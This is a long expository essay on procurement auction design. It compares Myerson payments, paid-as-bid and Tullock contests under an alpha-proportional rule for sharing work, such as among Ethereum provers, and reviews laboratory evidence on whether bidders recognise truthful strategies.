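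This is the revelation principle. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (2026) states that for any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a mechanism in which people just report their private information, and reporting it honestly is an equilibrium with the same outcome. The principle covers one equilibrium at a time, so the new mechanism need not reproduce the original's other equilibria, and it may also have dishonest ones.

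The case for honest reporting is also weaker here than under the Myerson payment, because honesty is best only on average and only if the other producers are honest too. A producer with a cost of 0.40 who learned that the rival had reported 0.90 would want to report just under 0.90 and receive almost 0.95 instead of 0.70.

The main difficulty is that the conversion requires knowing the distributions of all the bidders' values, which *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) uses to convert the first-price auction. Feffer and Tokarski point out that the rules of a first-price auction treat a given bid the same way whatever those distributions are, but its truthful version is a different mechanism for each set of distributions.

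Suppose the buyer believes that costs lie between 0 and 1, when they actually lie between 0 and 0.50. The auction still turns a report of 0.40 into a bid of 0.70. If the rival is honest, a producer whose cost is 0.40 and who reports it truthfully wins 20% of the time and earns 0.06 on average. By reporting 0.15 instead, the producer would bid 0.575, win 70% of the time and earn about 0.12. The buyer's mistake therefore makes lying about twice as profitable as telling the truth. In an ordinary first-price auction, producers who knew the true distribution would have bid lower.

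Mechanisms that are not truthful can use knowledge that bidders have and the auctioneer lacks. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026) gives an extreme case with one buyer and one seller, who each know the distribution of the other's value or cost. A simple mechanism picks one of them at random to name a take-it-or-leave-it price. In every equilibrium, it achieves at least half the gains from trade of the best mechanism designed for those distributions. A truthful mechanism that has to work for every distribution without a subsidy cannot guarantee any positive fraction of the best mechanism's gains.

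This argument supports non-truthful rules in general, but it is weaker in procurement, where a buyer can use a second-price auction to give a job to the cheapest producer without anyone needing to know the distribution. The Myerson payment likewise lets a buyer use the alpha-proportional rule without that knowledge.

The conversion also works in reverse. *Sample Complexity for Non-Truthful Mechanisms* (2016) starts with a truthful mechanism and calculates what each bidder would pay on average at each value. It then works out how they would bid if they had to pay their bids, and infers their values from those bids. A buyer could in principle use this method to combine paid-as-bid payments with the shares that honest bids would have produced. But the buyer would again have to know the distribution, and producers would find it much harder to see how their bids had become shares than to follow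 the payment, which is easy.

### Does shading disappear in a large market?

More competition for a single job reduces the markup because the runner-up's cost gets closer to the winner's. The effect differs when the amount of work grows with the number of producers. According to Pycia and Woodward, auctions of many identical units allocate securities and commodities worth trillions of dollars a year, and the choice of format is nearly always between paid-as-bid and a uniform price. Under a uniform price, all winners get the same price per unit, set at the margin between winning and losing bids.

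*Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2019) proposes a standard for large markets, where one bid among thousands hardly affects prices. Honesty must be a dominant strategy for a bidder who takes those prices as given. A bidder may still gain by lying in a small market, but that gain, averaged over what the others might bid, must become negligible as the market grows. Uniform pricing meets this standard, but paid-as-bid does not.

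To see why, take ten producers who can each do one unit of work, with costs of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The buyer needs five units and pays every winner the highest winning bid. If all bid honestly, the price is 0.45. Any of the five winners could bid just under 0.55 instead, become the one who sets the price, and gain almost 0.10. With 1,000 producers spread evenly over the same range and 500 units to buy, the next losing bid is only 0.001 above the price, so no winner can gain more than that. (If the price is the lowest losing bid and each producer has one unit to offer, nobody can gain anything even in a small market.)

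Under paid-as-bid, the gain from bidding above cost hardly shrinks as the market grows. In the market of ten, a producer with a cost of 0.25 who bids just under 0.55 gains almost 0.30 compared with an honest bid. In the market of 1,000, a producer with about the same cost can bid just over 0.50 and gain about 0.25. They can't influence the cutoff between winning and losing, but they can still raise their price because they are paid their own bid. A producer who takes the cutoff as given does best by bidding just below it, whether their cost is 0.05 or 0.45.

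If all the cheap producers do this, the buyer ends up paying about 0.50 per unit under either rule. But under paid-as-bid, each producer has to predict the cutoff, and will lose the work if its guess is too high or be paid less than it could have been if its guess is too low. Under a uniform price, producers can bid their cost and the auction determines the cutoff.

The alpha-proportional rule has no cutoff, and in a large market it makes shading much easier. When many producers each have a small share, the term 1 − *x* in the best-reply condition is close to 1, and the best bid is close to

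*b* = *c* × α/(α − 1)

With alpha at 3, every producer should bid about 1.5 times their cost. Even a producer with 1% of the work should bid 1.51 times their cost, so paid-as-bid is no closer to being truthful. But the markup no longer depends on what rivals do. Since all producers multiply their cost by nearly the same number, their shares of the work are almost the same as if they had all bid their cost.

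The Myerson payment simplifies in the same way. For a producer with a small share, the premium is about half of *b* × *x*, so the payment is about 1.5 × *b* × *x*. The two rules then give nearly the same shares and payments, and the only difference is whether the producer or the auction multiplies by 1.5.

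## Paid-as-bid when the work is shared among producers

The two payment rules lead to different outcomes when only a few producers share the work. Paid-as-bid then moves much of the work to the more expensive producers, and the buyer may pay more or less than under Myerson payments, depending on alpha.

### Why a buyer might want several suppliers

Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, relies on computers called validators to approve each new block of transactions. They normally repeat every calculation in a block to check it, so the network can't run faster than its slowest validator. Ethereum's developers want to buy the calculations from specialists instead. A specialist, called a prover, would attach a validity proof, a short certificate that the result is correct. Proofs take a lot of computing to make but very little to check. The designers of the alpha-proportional rule estimate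 that making a proof currently costs about five cents per block.

A prover can't pass off a wrong result, but it can stop working. Bahrani, Neuder and Weinberg (2026), in *Adversarial Procurement in Blockchains*, point out that a chain with a single prover would halt if that prover switched off its machines, and that somebody might bribe it to do so at a profitable moment. An auction that always picks the cheapest prover pushes the network towards having only one, because provers who never win have little reason to stay.

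Other buyers have the same worry. In *Competition for Procurement Shares*, Alcalde and Dahm (2011) note that the United States ran short of influenza vaccine in 2004 because one of its two suppliers failed to produce its half.

As that case shows, dividing the work limits the damage from a failure but doesn't provide a backup. Bahrani and colleagues propose a scheme with backups, in which the network asks one randomly chosen prover for the proof and also asks each member of a reserve group with some probability. *On Ethereum Prover Market Design* quotes another plan, in which validators would check perhaps three proofs of the same block, each from different software. Both plans pay for the same work more than once, while the alpha-proportional rule pays for it only once and is mainly useful for keeping several producers in business for the next auction.

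How much that is worth is an open question. The rule's designers concede that people who build blockchains often treat decentralisation as an axiom. A buyer can use their theory to work out what a given alpha costs, but not to decide which alpha to choose.

### What the rule minimises

Instead of social cost, the alpha-proportional rule minimises a sum that penalises large shares. If everyone bids honestly, that sum is

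*c*₁ × *x*₁^(1 + 1/α) + *c*₂ × *x*₂^(1 + 1/α) + …

Because of the extra 1/α in the exponent, each additional slice for the same producer adds more to the sum than the one before it.

At the minimum, moving a tiny amount of work from one producer to another does not change the sum, so *c* × *x*^(1/α) must be the same for every producer. Shares must therefore be proportional to *c*^(−α), which is the alpha-proportional rule. In the running example, alpha is 3, the costs are 1 and 2, and the honest shares are 8/9 and 1/9. Both 1 × (8/9)^(1/3) and 2 × (1/9)^(1/3) come to 0.96.

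When alpha is close to zero, the exponent is very large and the penalty on large shares outweighs any difference in cost, so every producer gets the same share. When alpha is very large, the exponent is almost 1 and the sum is almost the ordinary social cost.

The designers also prove that, for any alpha of at least 1, honest bidding by *n* producers leads to a social cost of at most 1 + (*n*/α)^(1/α) times the minimum. This bound is much too loose when alpha is large, because it approaches 2 as alpha grows, while the rule approaches winner-take-all, which minimizes the social cost. For two producers and an alpha of 10, the bound is 1.85 times the minimum, but the worst possible ratio is 1.03.

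Under honest bidding, the ratio is worst when costs differ moderately. With two producers and an alpha of 3, it peaks at 1.12, when one producer's cost is about 1.7 times the other's. If the gap widens further, the ratio falls because the expensive producer's share shrinks faster than their cost grows.

### False identities and the Tullock contest

Myerson payments are complicated, and they protect the buyer only against lies about cost. On a blockchain, anyone can open new accounts, so one producer can also bid as several.

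Suppose the producer with a cost of 2 registers twice and bids 2 from each account. The weights are now 1, 1/8 and 1/8, so the two accounts together get 1/5 of the work instead of 1/9, and the producer's profit rises from 0.12 to 0.21. With ten accounts, the producer would get 56% of the work and a profit of 0.57. A second-price auction with one winner does not have this problem, because a second account could only lower the price its owner receives.

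The designers propose a separate remedy for each weakness. Against false identities, they suggest a Tullock contest, in which people spend money to compete for a prize and each one's chance or share is proportional to what they spend. The buyer puts up a fixed budget *B*. Each producer offers a sum *b*, which they lose in any case, and gets a share of both the work and the budget:

share = *b* ÷ (the sum of all offers)

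profit = (*B* − *c*) × share − *b*

Here a higher offer brings more work, the reverse of what happens in the usual procurement auction. Splitting an offer between two accounts changes nothing, because the shares depend only on totals.

With a budget of 3 and the same two producers, a unit of work is worth 3 − 1 = 2 to the cheaper producer and 3 − 2 = 1 to the other. In equilibrium they offer 4/9 and 2/9, so the cheaper producer does 2/3 of the work. The buyer hands out 3 and gets 2/3 back, so it pays 2.33 in total. The social cost is 1.33.

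The budget plays the same role as alpha in the other rule. If it is barely above 2, the expensive producer hardly competes. At a budget of 10, the shares are 53% and 47% and the net bill is 5.76. The shares approach equality as the budget grows without limit.

The limit on waste also depends on the budget. In *Parameterized Supply Function Bidding*, Johari and Tsitsiklis recall their earlier proof that a contest of this kind achieves at least 75% of the best possible total value. In procurement, the value of giving the work to a producer is *B* − *c*, so the 75% guarantee limits the social cost to at most (*B* + 3*c*)/4, where *c* is now the lowest cost. With a lowest cost of 1, this limit is 1.50 for a budget of 3 but almost 26 for a budget of 100, because a quarter of a large value can be many times the cost of the work.

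Garimidi, Neuder and Roughgarden, who also designed the alpha-proportional rule, observe in a letter that Tullock contests arise naturally in blockchains, where both resistance to false identities and decentralisation matter. Bahrani and colleagues describe the Succinct network, a market for validity proofs, as effectively a Tullock contest, and Succinct's *Whitepapers* page presents "proof contests" as the network's incentive mechanism. But Succinct gives provers simpler instructions. They name a price and receive it if their bid wins and the proof arrives on time. Every prover must also lock up a minimum deposit, which makes extra accounts more expensive.

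In the contest, producers can lose money because they forfeit their offers even if rivals outspend them. The designers' other remedy, paid-as-bid with alpha-proportional shares, avoids that risk and has a simple payment, but is again vulnerable to false identities.

The designers assume that producers know one another's costs in both the Tullock contest and paid-as-bid. If producers had to guess these costs, the Myerson figures would stay the same, because honest bidding would still be dominant. The figures for the other two mechanisms would change in ways the designers leave for later work.

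### Where paid-as-bid bids settle

The best-reply condition sets the markup at 1 ÷ (α × (1 − *x*)) of the bid, because raising a bid by 1% costs a producer about α × (1 − *x*)% of their share. Solving the condition for *b* gives

*b* = α × *c* × (1 − *x*) ÷ (α × (1 − *x*) − 1)

The formula alone does not determine the bids, because *x* depends on all of them. In an equilibrium, the formula must hold for all producers at once, with the shares that result from their bids.

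In the running example, the bids climb a long way before that happens. If the rival bids their cost of 2, the cheaper producer's best reply is 2.27. The rival's best reply to that is 3.48, the cheaper producer then bids 3.37, and the rival bids 4.12. The bids settle at 4.41 and 4.83. Neither producer can then gain by changing their bid, although both are asking for more than twice their cost.

| | Myerson payments | Paid-as-bid |
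|---|---|---|
| Cheaper producer: bid | 1 | 4.41 |
| Cheaper producer: share | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Cheaper producer: payment | 2.34 | 2.51 |
| Cheaper producer: profit | 1.45 | 1.94 |
| Expensive producer: bid | 2 | 4.83 |
| Expensive producer: share | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| Expensive producer: payment | 0.34 | 2.08 |
| Expensive producer: profit | 0.12 | 1.22 |
| Social cost | 1.11 | 1.43 |
| Total payment | 2.68 | 4.59 |

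The buyer pays 1.91 more under paid-as-bid, and 1.74 of that goes to the expensive producer. The cheaper producer receives slightly more money for much less work. The two bids are only 10% apart, so the rule barely distinguishes the cheaper producer from the expensive one.

The formula also limits how much work anyone can do. If a producer's share *x* is so large that α × (1 − *x*) is 1 or less, they lose at most about 1% of their share by raising their bid 1%, so their revenue doesn't fall, but they do less work. They would therefore keep raising their bid until their share dropped below 1 − 1/α. When α is 3, every producer ends up with less than 2/3 of the work, however low their costs are, whereas honest bidding gives the cheaper producer 89%.

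All *n* shares must add up to 1 while each stays below 1 − 1/α. That is possible only if *n* × (1 − 1/α) is more than 1, which means

α > *n*/(*n* − 1)

An equilibrium exists only if alpha is above 2 with two producers, or above 1.11 with ten. Below that threshold, some producer always wants to bid more.

Above this threshold, there is exactly one equilibrium. The alpha-proportional rule makes *b* × *x*^(1/α) the same for every producer. When *b* is the equilibrium bid, this product equals the producer's cost times an expression that depends only on alpha and the producer's share, and rises with the share. The common level of the product therefore determines each producer's share. A higher level means a larger share for everyone, so the shares add up to 1 at only one level.

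An alpha of 1, which makes shares inversely proportional to bids, is too low for any number of producers. An even simpler rule, proportional procurement, also fails. The buyer gives each producer work in proportion to their bid and pays them the whole bid, whatever their share. A producer who adds 100 to their bid receives 100 more but never has to do more than the whole job, so there is no highest bid worth making. Johari (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in Market Mechanisms for Resource Allocation*, studied producers competing to meet a fixed demand, and the alpha-proportional rule's designers credit this thesis with showing that proportional procurement has no equilibrium.

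### What the buyer pays for a simpler payment

At an alpha of 3, paid-as-bid costs the buyer 71% more than Myerson payments. The difference shrinks as alpha rises, and then changes sign. With costs of 1 and 2, the outcomes are:

| Alpha | Cheaper producer's share, Myerson | Cheaper producer's share, paid-as-bid | Total payment, Myerson | Total payment, paid-as-bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 2.68 | 4.59 |
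| 5 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 2.19 | 2.61 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 2.03 | 2.05 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 2.01 | 1.93 |

Comparing the two payment rules at the same alpha can mislead, because the same alpha produces different shares under each rule. A buyer who wants the work split 8/9 to 1/9 would choose an alpha of 3 under Myerson payments and pay 2.68. Under paid-as-bid, the buyer would need an alpha of about 19. The producers would then bid 1.91 and 2.13, and the buyer would pay 1.93 for the same split and the same social cost.

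That is even less than the 2 that a second-price auction would cost. With one winner, the cheaper producer has no reason to bid far below 2. When the work is divided, a lower bid wins more of it, so the cheaper producer bids 1.91. The buyer saves more on 8/9 of the job than they pay extra for the remaining ninth.

Alcalde and Dahm had found the same effect in a different auction for two suppliers. The buyer announces a budget, and the shares depend on each supplier's discount, which is how far below the budget it bids. The higher bidder's share is half the ratio of its discount to the other supplier's, and the lower bidder gets the rest. The buyer pays each supplier its own bid per unit. A more general version has a parameter that, like alpha, runs from equal shares to a first-price auction, and each value of the parameter gives a single equilibrium.

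They show that a buyer who knows both costs can always set the budget so that it pays less than in a standard auction. With costs of 0 and 1, the best budget lowers the bill to 0.945, compared with 1 in a second-price auction, and the higher-cost supplier gets about 11% of the work. With costs of 1 and 2, as in the running example, the bill is about 1.95.

These savings depend on a well-chosen budget or alpha. If the buyer in the running example announced a budget of 4, Alcalde and Dahm's auction would cost 2.87. The right setting depends on the producers' costs, which the buyer doesn't know. An alpha of 3 with Myerson payments is a poor deal in this example, but the buyer knows that the bids are honest and can use them to adjust alpha next time. Under paid-as-bid, the buyer would have to estimate the producers' costs from inflated bids.

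More competition helps only up to a point. If *n* producers all have the same cost, each gets a share of 1/*n*, and the equilibrium bid is

*b* = *c* × α × (*n* − 1) ÷ (α × (*n* − 1) − *n*)

When alpha is 3 and every producer has a cost of 1, each bids 3 if there are two producers, 2 if there are three, and 1.59 if there are ten. As more join, the bid approaches α/(α − 1) times the cost, which is 1.5 here, rather than the cost itself. In a first-price auction, a slightly lower bid can win the whole job, so competition between many bidders with equal costs removes the profit. Under the alpha-proportional rule, bidding 1% lower wins only about 3% more work, even with many rivals.

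The Myerson payment per unit also approaches 1.5 as the number of producers grows. With two equal producers, the Myerson payment is 1.75 per unit and the paid-as-bid payment is 3. With ten, they are 1.53 and 1.59. Under either rule, a buyer with many producers has to raise alpha to get a lower price.

### When costs are far apart

Suppose the expensive producer's cost is 20 instead of 2, and alpha is still 3. Honest bidding would give that producer 1/8001 of the work, and the social cost would be 1.002. Under paid-as-bid, the cheaper producer's share can't reach 2/3. The equilibrium bids are about 32.8 and 40.7, the expensive producer does 34% of the work, and the social cost is 7.5. The total payment is about 35, compared with 24 under Myerson payments.

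The price of anarchy is the worst ratio of the social cost at equilibrium to the lowest possible social cost. If the highest cost is *C* times the lowest, the cheapest producer does less than 1 − 1/α of the work. When all the others have the highest cost, the ratio is therefore more than 1 + (*C* − 1)/α. This grows without limit as *C* grows, whereas the ratio under honest bidding stays bounded for a fixed number of producers.

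The designers prove that, for alpha up to 5, the worst case is one cheap producer with all the others at the highest cost. In that case, the ratio moves towards *C* as the number of producers grows, because each extra producer takes some of the cheap one's work.

Their analysis gives a price of anarchy of at most 1.4 for 16 producers, a cost ratio of 2 and an alpha of 4, which looks wrong. Their equilibrium condition gives the cheap producer 34% of the work and the other 15 about 4.4% each, so the social cost is 0.34 × 1 + 0.66 × 2, or about 1.66. Even honest bids would lead to a social cost of 1.48. A figure just below 1.4 would be right for two producers, where the same condition gives 1.38. The error doesn't affect their theorems, but a buyer who relied on the figure would underestimate the waste.

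Total cost can be much lower in a market that isn't designed to spread the work. Johari and Tsitsiklis analyse one in which each producer submits a single number, the revenue they are willing to give up, and the buyer uses these numbers to set one price per unit for everyone. With *N* producers, the total cost in equilibrium is at most 1 + 1/(*N* − 2) times the minimum, or about 7% above it for 16 producers. Unlike the waste under the alpha-proportional rule, this excess disappears as more producers join, even if one of them is much larger than the rest. But one producer may get the whole job, and there is no equilibrium with only two producers.

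The buyer's bill has no upper limit under paid-as-bid, for the same reason that social cost has none. When two producers share the work, the more expensive one always gets more than 1/α of it and won't do it at a loss. If α is 3 and that producer's cost for all the work is 3,000, it would be paid more than 1,000.

A maximum bid limits what the buyer pays, as it does with Myerson payments. It also changes the equilibrium, since a producer whose cost is below the maximum might otherwise bid above it. The designers leave the general solution open, but it is easy to find for the running example. With a maximum of 4, the expensive producer would bid higher if allowed, so it bids exactly 4, and the cheaper producer's best reply is 3.76. The buyer pays 3.87 instead of 4.59, although Myerson payments with the same maximum would cost only 2.41. Social cost rises slightly, from 1.43 to 1.45, because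 the two bids are closer together.

### When one producer takes everything

As alpha grows without limit, paid-as-bid becomes a first-price auction. If the producers in the running example know each other's costs, the cheaper one bids just under 2 and wins, so the outcome is efficient. The outcome can be inefficient when producers have to guess each other's costs, because the cheaper one may bid too far above its own cost and lose.

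Even then, the loss is limited, and Roughgarden and colleagues explain why with a short argument for sales. In any equilibrium, a bidder with value *v* could bid *v*/2 instead of their usual bid. If this bid wins, they make a profit of *v*/2. If it loses, somebody else bid at least *v*/2, so the selling price *p* was already at least that high. In both cases, their profit is at least *v*/2 − *p*.

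In equilibrium, the usual bid does at least as well on average as this alternative. So the bidder with the highest value makes an average profit of at least half that value, minus the price. The other bidders make at least zero, and the seller receives the price. The price cancels when we add these up, so total profit and revenue are at least half of the highest value. This total equals the winner's value, so the auction achieves at least half of the best possible welfare. Bidders don't need to know whether they have the highest value, because *v*/2 depends only on their own.

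A random alternative bid raises the guarantee from 50% to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The bidder picks a bid *b* between 0 and (1 − 1/e) × *v*, with probability density 1/(*v* − *b*). Winning with that bid earns *v* − *b*, which cancels the density, so the average profit is at least (1 − 1/e) × *v* − *p*. The rest of the argument is the same.

This guarantee is still below the exact figure of 1 − 1/e², or about 86.5%, which earlier work had placed between 74.3% and 86.9%. Jin and Lu (2022) proved the exact figure in *First Price Auction is 1 − 1/e² Efficient* by narrowing the possible worst auctions down to one kind. In it, one bidder always has a value of 1 and faces a crowd of weaker bidders. Each weaker bidder has little effect alone, but together they sometimes beat the strong bidder, who is trying to win at a low price.

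A guarantee about value gives a weaker guarantee about cost, as with the Tullock contest. Johari and Tsitsiklis warn that the ratios for value and cost are not directly related. In procurement, the value of giving a producer the job is the maximum bid minus their cost. If the maximum is 10 and the lowest cost is always 1, the best possible value is 9. Guaranteeing 86.5% of that, or 7.78, only ensures that the average cost of the work stays below about 2.2. With a maximum of 100, the same guarantee allows an average cost of about 14.

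Both the 63% and the 86.5% hold when bidders play an equilibrium. Roughgarden and colleagues show that the 63% also holds for bidders who take part in many auctions and learn to do as well on average as they would have done with any fixed bid. Jin and Lu's proof of the 86.5% covers only Bayes-Nash equilibria among bidders with independent values.

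## Whether bidders can see which bid is best

In laboratory experiments, most people don't notice that bidding their true value is the best strategy in a truthful auction, even though noticing this seems much easier than working out the best bid in a first-price auction.

### Why honesty is hard to spot

Take a sealed second-price sale, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Somebody who values the item at $40 is tempted to bid $50 to improve their chances. To find out whether that is wise, they have to go through what their rivals might bid:

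| Highest rival bid | Profit from bidding $40 | Profit from bidding $50 |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | $10 | $10 |
| $45 | $0 | −$5 |
| $60 | $0 | $0 |

A bid of $50 never does better than a bid of $40 and sometimes does worse. But a bidder who doesn't compare the two bids case by case may notice only that $50 wins more often and that winners usually pay less than they bid. As Li points out, all the extra wins come at prices between $40 and $50, when the bidder would rather lose.

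Vickrey argued for honest bidding by comparing the sealed auction to a rising-price auction (also called an ascending or clock auction). In a rising-price auction, the price starts low and climbs, and bidders drop out until one is left, who pays the current price. A bidder who values the item at $40 should clearly stay in below $40 and leave above it. A bid in the sealed auction works like an instruction to stay in up to that price, so an honest bid must be best there too. Vickrey called the two formats "logically isomorphic", and for a bidder who reasons perfectly they are the same auction.

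### Honesty that a bidder can see at once

In 2017 Li proposed a stricter standard that separates the two formats. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at any point where a bidder might first depart from it, the worst outcome of following it is at least as good as the best outcome of departing. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if bidding truthfully is obviously dominant for every bidder.

The rising-price auction passes this test. Suppose the price has reached $25 and the bidder with a value of $40 is deciding whether to quit. Quitting brings zero. Staying in, with a plan to leave at $40, brings $10 if the last rival quits at $30 and zero if that rival holds out until $45. Even the worst result of staying is as good as quitting. Once the price is above $40, quitting still brings zero, and staying can bring only zero or a loss. The bidder never needs to know when the last rival will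 quit.

In the sealed auction, the bidder makes a single decision before learning anything. The worst result of a truthful $40 bid is zero, as when the highest rival bid is $45. Bidding $50 can bring $10, as when the highest rival bid is $30. Since $10 is more than zero, the sealed auction fails the test. This comparison favors the $50 bid because it sets a good case for that bid against a bad case for the truthful one. But a confused bidder might compare them this way, and the test requires the truthful bid to look at least as good even then.

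Few auctions pass this test. Li reports that the rising-price auction is the only one that does among those that give the item to the bidder who values it most and charge only the winner. A buyer of work can use the reverse, an auction with a falling price, as the US Federal Communications Commission did with television stations. Li also proved that a mechanism passes if and only if participants can tell that honesty is best from a description that leaves out how others' choices affect the result. The television stations could tell this.

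A strategy can also meet the standard and still be hard to find. In a chess position where White can force a win, the winning strategy is obviously dominant, because its worst result is a win and no other strategy can do better, but players often miss it. Marek Pycia and Peter Troyan therefore proposed further standards in 2023 that limit how far ahead a participant has to plan. The rising-price auction still works well for a bidder who looks only one step ahead. If the bidder keeps asking whether to accept the next price and then quit, they stay in until the price reaches their value.

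Dividing the work between producers makes it harder for them to see that honest bidding is best. Suppose a buyer uses the alpha-proportional rule with alpha at 3 and Myerson payments, and collects bids from two producers with a falling price. Each producer's bid is the price at which they quit, and neither sees when the other quits. A producer with a cost of 1 should quit when the price reaches 1. Quitting then earns a profit of 1.45 if the rival has already quit at 2, but almost no profit if the rival stays in until the price is near zero. Staying in slightly longer could also earn nearly 1.45, which is far more than the worst result of quitting. Honesty is therefore still a dominant strategy in this auction, but the falling price doesn't make it an obviously dominant one.

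### How much guessing paid-as-bid demands

Paid-as-bid has no dominant strategy under the usual allocation rules, so it can't pass Shengwu Li's test. But mechanisms without dominant strategies also vary in difficulty. In 2019, Tilman Börgers and Jiangtao Li suggested sorting them by whether a participant can choose a strategy using only beliefs about the others' costs or values, or must also think about what the others believe. Shengwu Li's survey explains this approach.

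A strategy is undominated if no other strategy is always at least as good and sometimes better. A mechanism is strategically simple if each participant, whatever they believe about the others' costs or values, has a strategy that is best against every undominated strategy the others might use.

Suppose a seller names a price and a buyer takes it or leaves it. The buyer should accept any price below their value, so the seller needs to think only about how high that value might be. This mechanism is strategically simple, although the seller has no dominant strategy. Suppose instead that both name a price at the same time, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. The seller has to guess how far below their value the buyer will bid. That depends on what the buyer expects from the seller, which depends on what the buyer thinks the seller expects,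 and so on.

Paid-as-bid creates the second kind of problem. In the running example, with alpha at 3, suppose the producer with a cost of 1 knows that the rival's cost is 2. The producer can expect a sensible rival to bid at least 3, because the best markup is always more than 1/alpha of the bid, which makes any bid below 1.5 times cost a mistake whatever anyone else does. But every bid above 3 is the rival's best reply to something others might do, and the cheaper producer's best bid depends on which one the rival chooses. It is 3 if the rival bids 3, and 5.32 if the rival bids 6. Even knowing the rival's cost exactly, the producer can't tell which bid is best, so this auction isn't strategically simple.

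Börgers and Li found that, under fairly general conditions, a mechanism is strategically simple only if one participant's choice decides the outcome once everyone has discarded their dominated strategies. Which participant that is may depend on the participants' costs and values. When several producers share work under paid-as-bid, each has many undominated bids, and each bid changes everyone's share.

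The guessing matters much less when many small producers share the work, because the best bid is then close to a fixed multiple of cost. Bidding in a paid-as-bid auction becomes nearly as easy as in a truthful one, if someone tells producers the multiple or they can work it out.

### Rising prices and sealed bids in the laboratory

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually can't tell whether a bid is honest, because they don't know what the item is worth to the bidder. John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin got around this in 1987 by auctioning an imaginary prize. They gave each participant a dollar value for the prize and paid the winner that value minus the price. They randomly assigned people to rising-price or sealed second-price auctions, and each person played the same format 30 times with new values each time. Li describes the results.

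If everyone bids honestly, the price equals the second-highest value in both formats. The price matched that value in 76% of the rising-price auctions, where people quickly worked out what to do. It matched in at most 20% of the sealed auctions, where prices were still far from that value after 30 rounds. Several later experiments found the same gap.

Li found a similar pattern in an experiment without payments, in which four people divided four prizes. When they took turns to pick, 93% of games ended as honest play predicts, compared with only 64% when they submitted ranked lists and a computer used the lists to pick for them in turn. Other researchers have suggested that people who dislike disappointment may misreport their rankings on purpose, to avoid hoping for a prize they might not get. That explanation is less convincing for the sealed auction, where many people bid too much and risk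 losing money.

Part of the gap comes from how researchers describe the auction. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch found in 2022 that more people bid honestly in a sealed second-price auction when the description showed how it resembles a rising-price auction. An auctioneer who can't run a live clock can still describe the sealed bid as the price at which the bidder would drop out.

### Practice and advice

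The simplest remedy is to tell bidders what to do. Masuda, Mikami and colleagues tested this in *The net effect of advice on strategy-proof mechanisms* (2022) with students at Osaka University, who bid in groups of three for two identical items. A computer drew two values between 0 and 1,000 yen for each student, the higher for a first item and the lower for a second. One treatment used the multi-unit Vickrey auction. A student who won one item paid the highest losing bid from the other students, and a student who won both paid the sum of their two highest losing bids.

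All the students heard the rules, took a 17-question quiz on them and then played 25 rounds for money. Before the first round, the experimenters also gave some students a sheet with the advice that they would earn most by "bidding your valuations as they are, regardless of what others bid". They asked these students to consider whether this was true and let them decide whether to follow it.

With the advice, 46.9% of bids exactly matched the student's value, compared with 20.6% without it. Overbids fell from 63% to 45% of all bids, and underbids from 16% to 8%.

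More than 60% of the students in the Vickrey auction got every quiz question right, but this alone didn't help them bid. Among those without advice, students with perfect scores bid honestly 21.1% of the time, and the others 19.8%. People in the matching experiment also learned to calculate the result without seeing that honesty was best. Advice was more useful to students who understood the rules, raising honest bidding to 52% among those with perfect scores and to 36% among the rest.

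Some students may have followed the advice only because the experimenter gave it. To measure this, Masuda and colleagues gave the same advice to students in a pay-your-bid auction, where winners pay their own bids and the advice is false. Honest bidding rose only from 5.8% to 8.3%. They subtracted this rise from the rise in the Vickrey auction and attributed the remaining 23.8 percentage points to better understanding.

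That subtraction probably overstates the effect of understanding. In a pay-your-bid auction, anyone can see that bidding their full value leaves no profit, so bidders have a good reason to reject advice to do so. A student who did not understand the Vickrey auction had no such reason and may have followed the advice on trust. An auctioneer might not mind, as long as the bids are honest. But bidders are more likely to trust the advice in a university laboratory than in a market where the adviser also collects the money.

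Practice helps only a little. Without advice, honest bidding in the Vickrey auction rose from 18.5% in the first 13 rounds to 22.8% in the last 12. Masuda and colleagues found no sign that students learned from losing money on overbids. They note that Harstad (2000) found none either, but Cooper and Fang (2008) did. Garratt, Walker and Wooders (2012) recruited experienced eBay bidders, who were used to the winner paying roughly the second-highest bid. About four in five still did not bid their value.

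One reason may be that overbidding rarely loses money. Suppose the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. A person who values the item at $40 but always bids $50 loses money in one auction in ten, makes a profit in four, and gets nothing in the other five. A bidder could easily put the occasional loss down to bad luck.

A rising price is also less helpful when there is more than one item. Masuda and colleagues tested the Ausubel auction, in which the price climbs and each bidder decides when to cut their demand from two items to one, and then to none. Students could see when others cut their demand, so honesty was an equilibrium in this version but not a dominant strategy. Only half of the students got a perfect quiz score. The auction ends before winners reveal the most they would pay, so the fair comparison leaves out winning bids. Without advice, 30.5% of the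 remaining bids were honest in the Ausubel auction and 24.0% in the sealed Vickrey auction. With advice, the figures were 38.9% and 55.0%.

### Mistaking a truthful rule for paid-as-bid

People may also bid wrongly in a truthful mechanism because they assume they will be paid whatever they ask for. Cason and Plott (2014), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, gave students a card worth $2 and asked how much they would sell it back for. Each card had a randomly chosen price hidden under tape. If a student's offer was no higher than the hidden price, they sold the card at that price. Otherwise they redeemed it for $2. This task, known as the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, is in effect a second-price auction against a random number, and the best offer is $2.

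Only 16.7% of the students made an offer within five cents of that. Cason and Plott argue that the mistakes were not just random. Many students asked for more than $2, which would make sense if they believed they would be paid their own offer when they sold.

If that were the whole explanation, the same people should do well in a task that actually pays them their own offer. *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects* (Bull, Courty and colleagues, 2019) broadly replicated the original result, ran this comparison, and found that people must have had other misunderstandings too. Participants who saw both tasks together treated them as the same, even after a warning that they were different.

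Drichoutis and Nayga (2020), in *Game form recognition in preference elicitation, cognitive abilities and cognitive load*, tried to make the confusion worse. They gave 269 students in Athens a card worth €5, with a hidden price from €0 to €8. Half the students would sell at the hidden price, so their best offer was €5. The other half would sell at their own offer, so their best offer was €6.50. While deciding, each student had to remember either one letter or six.

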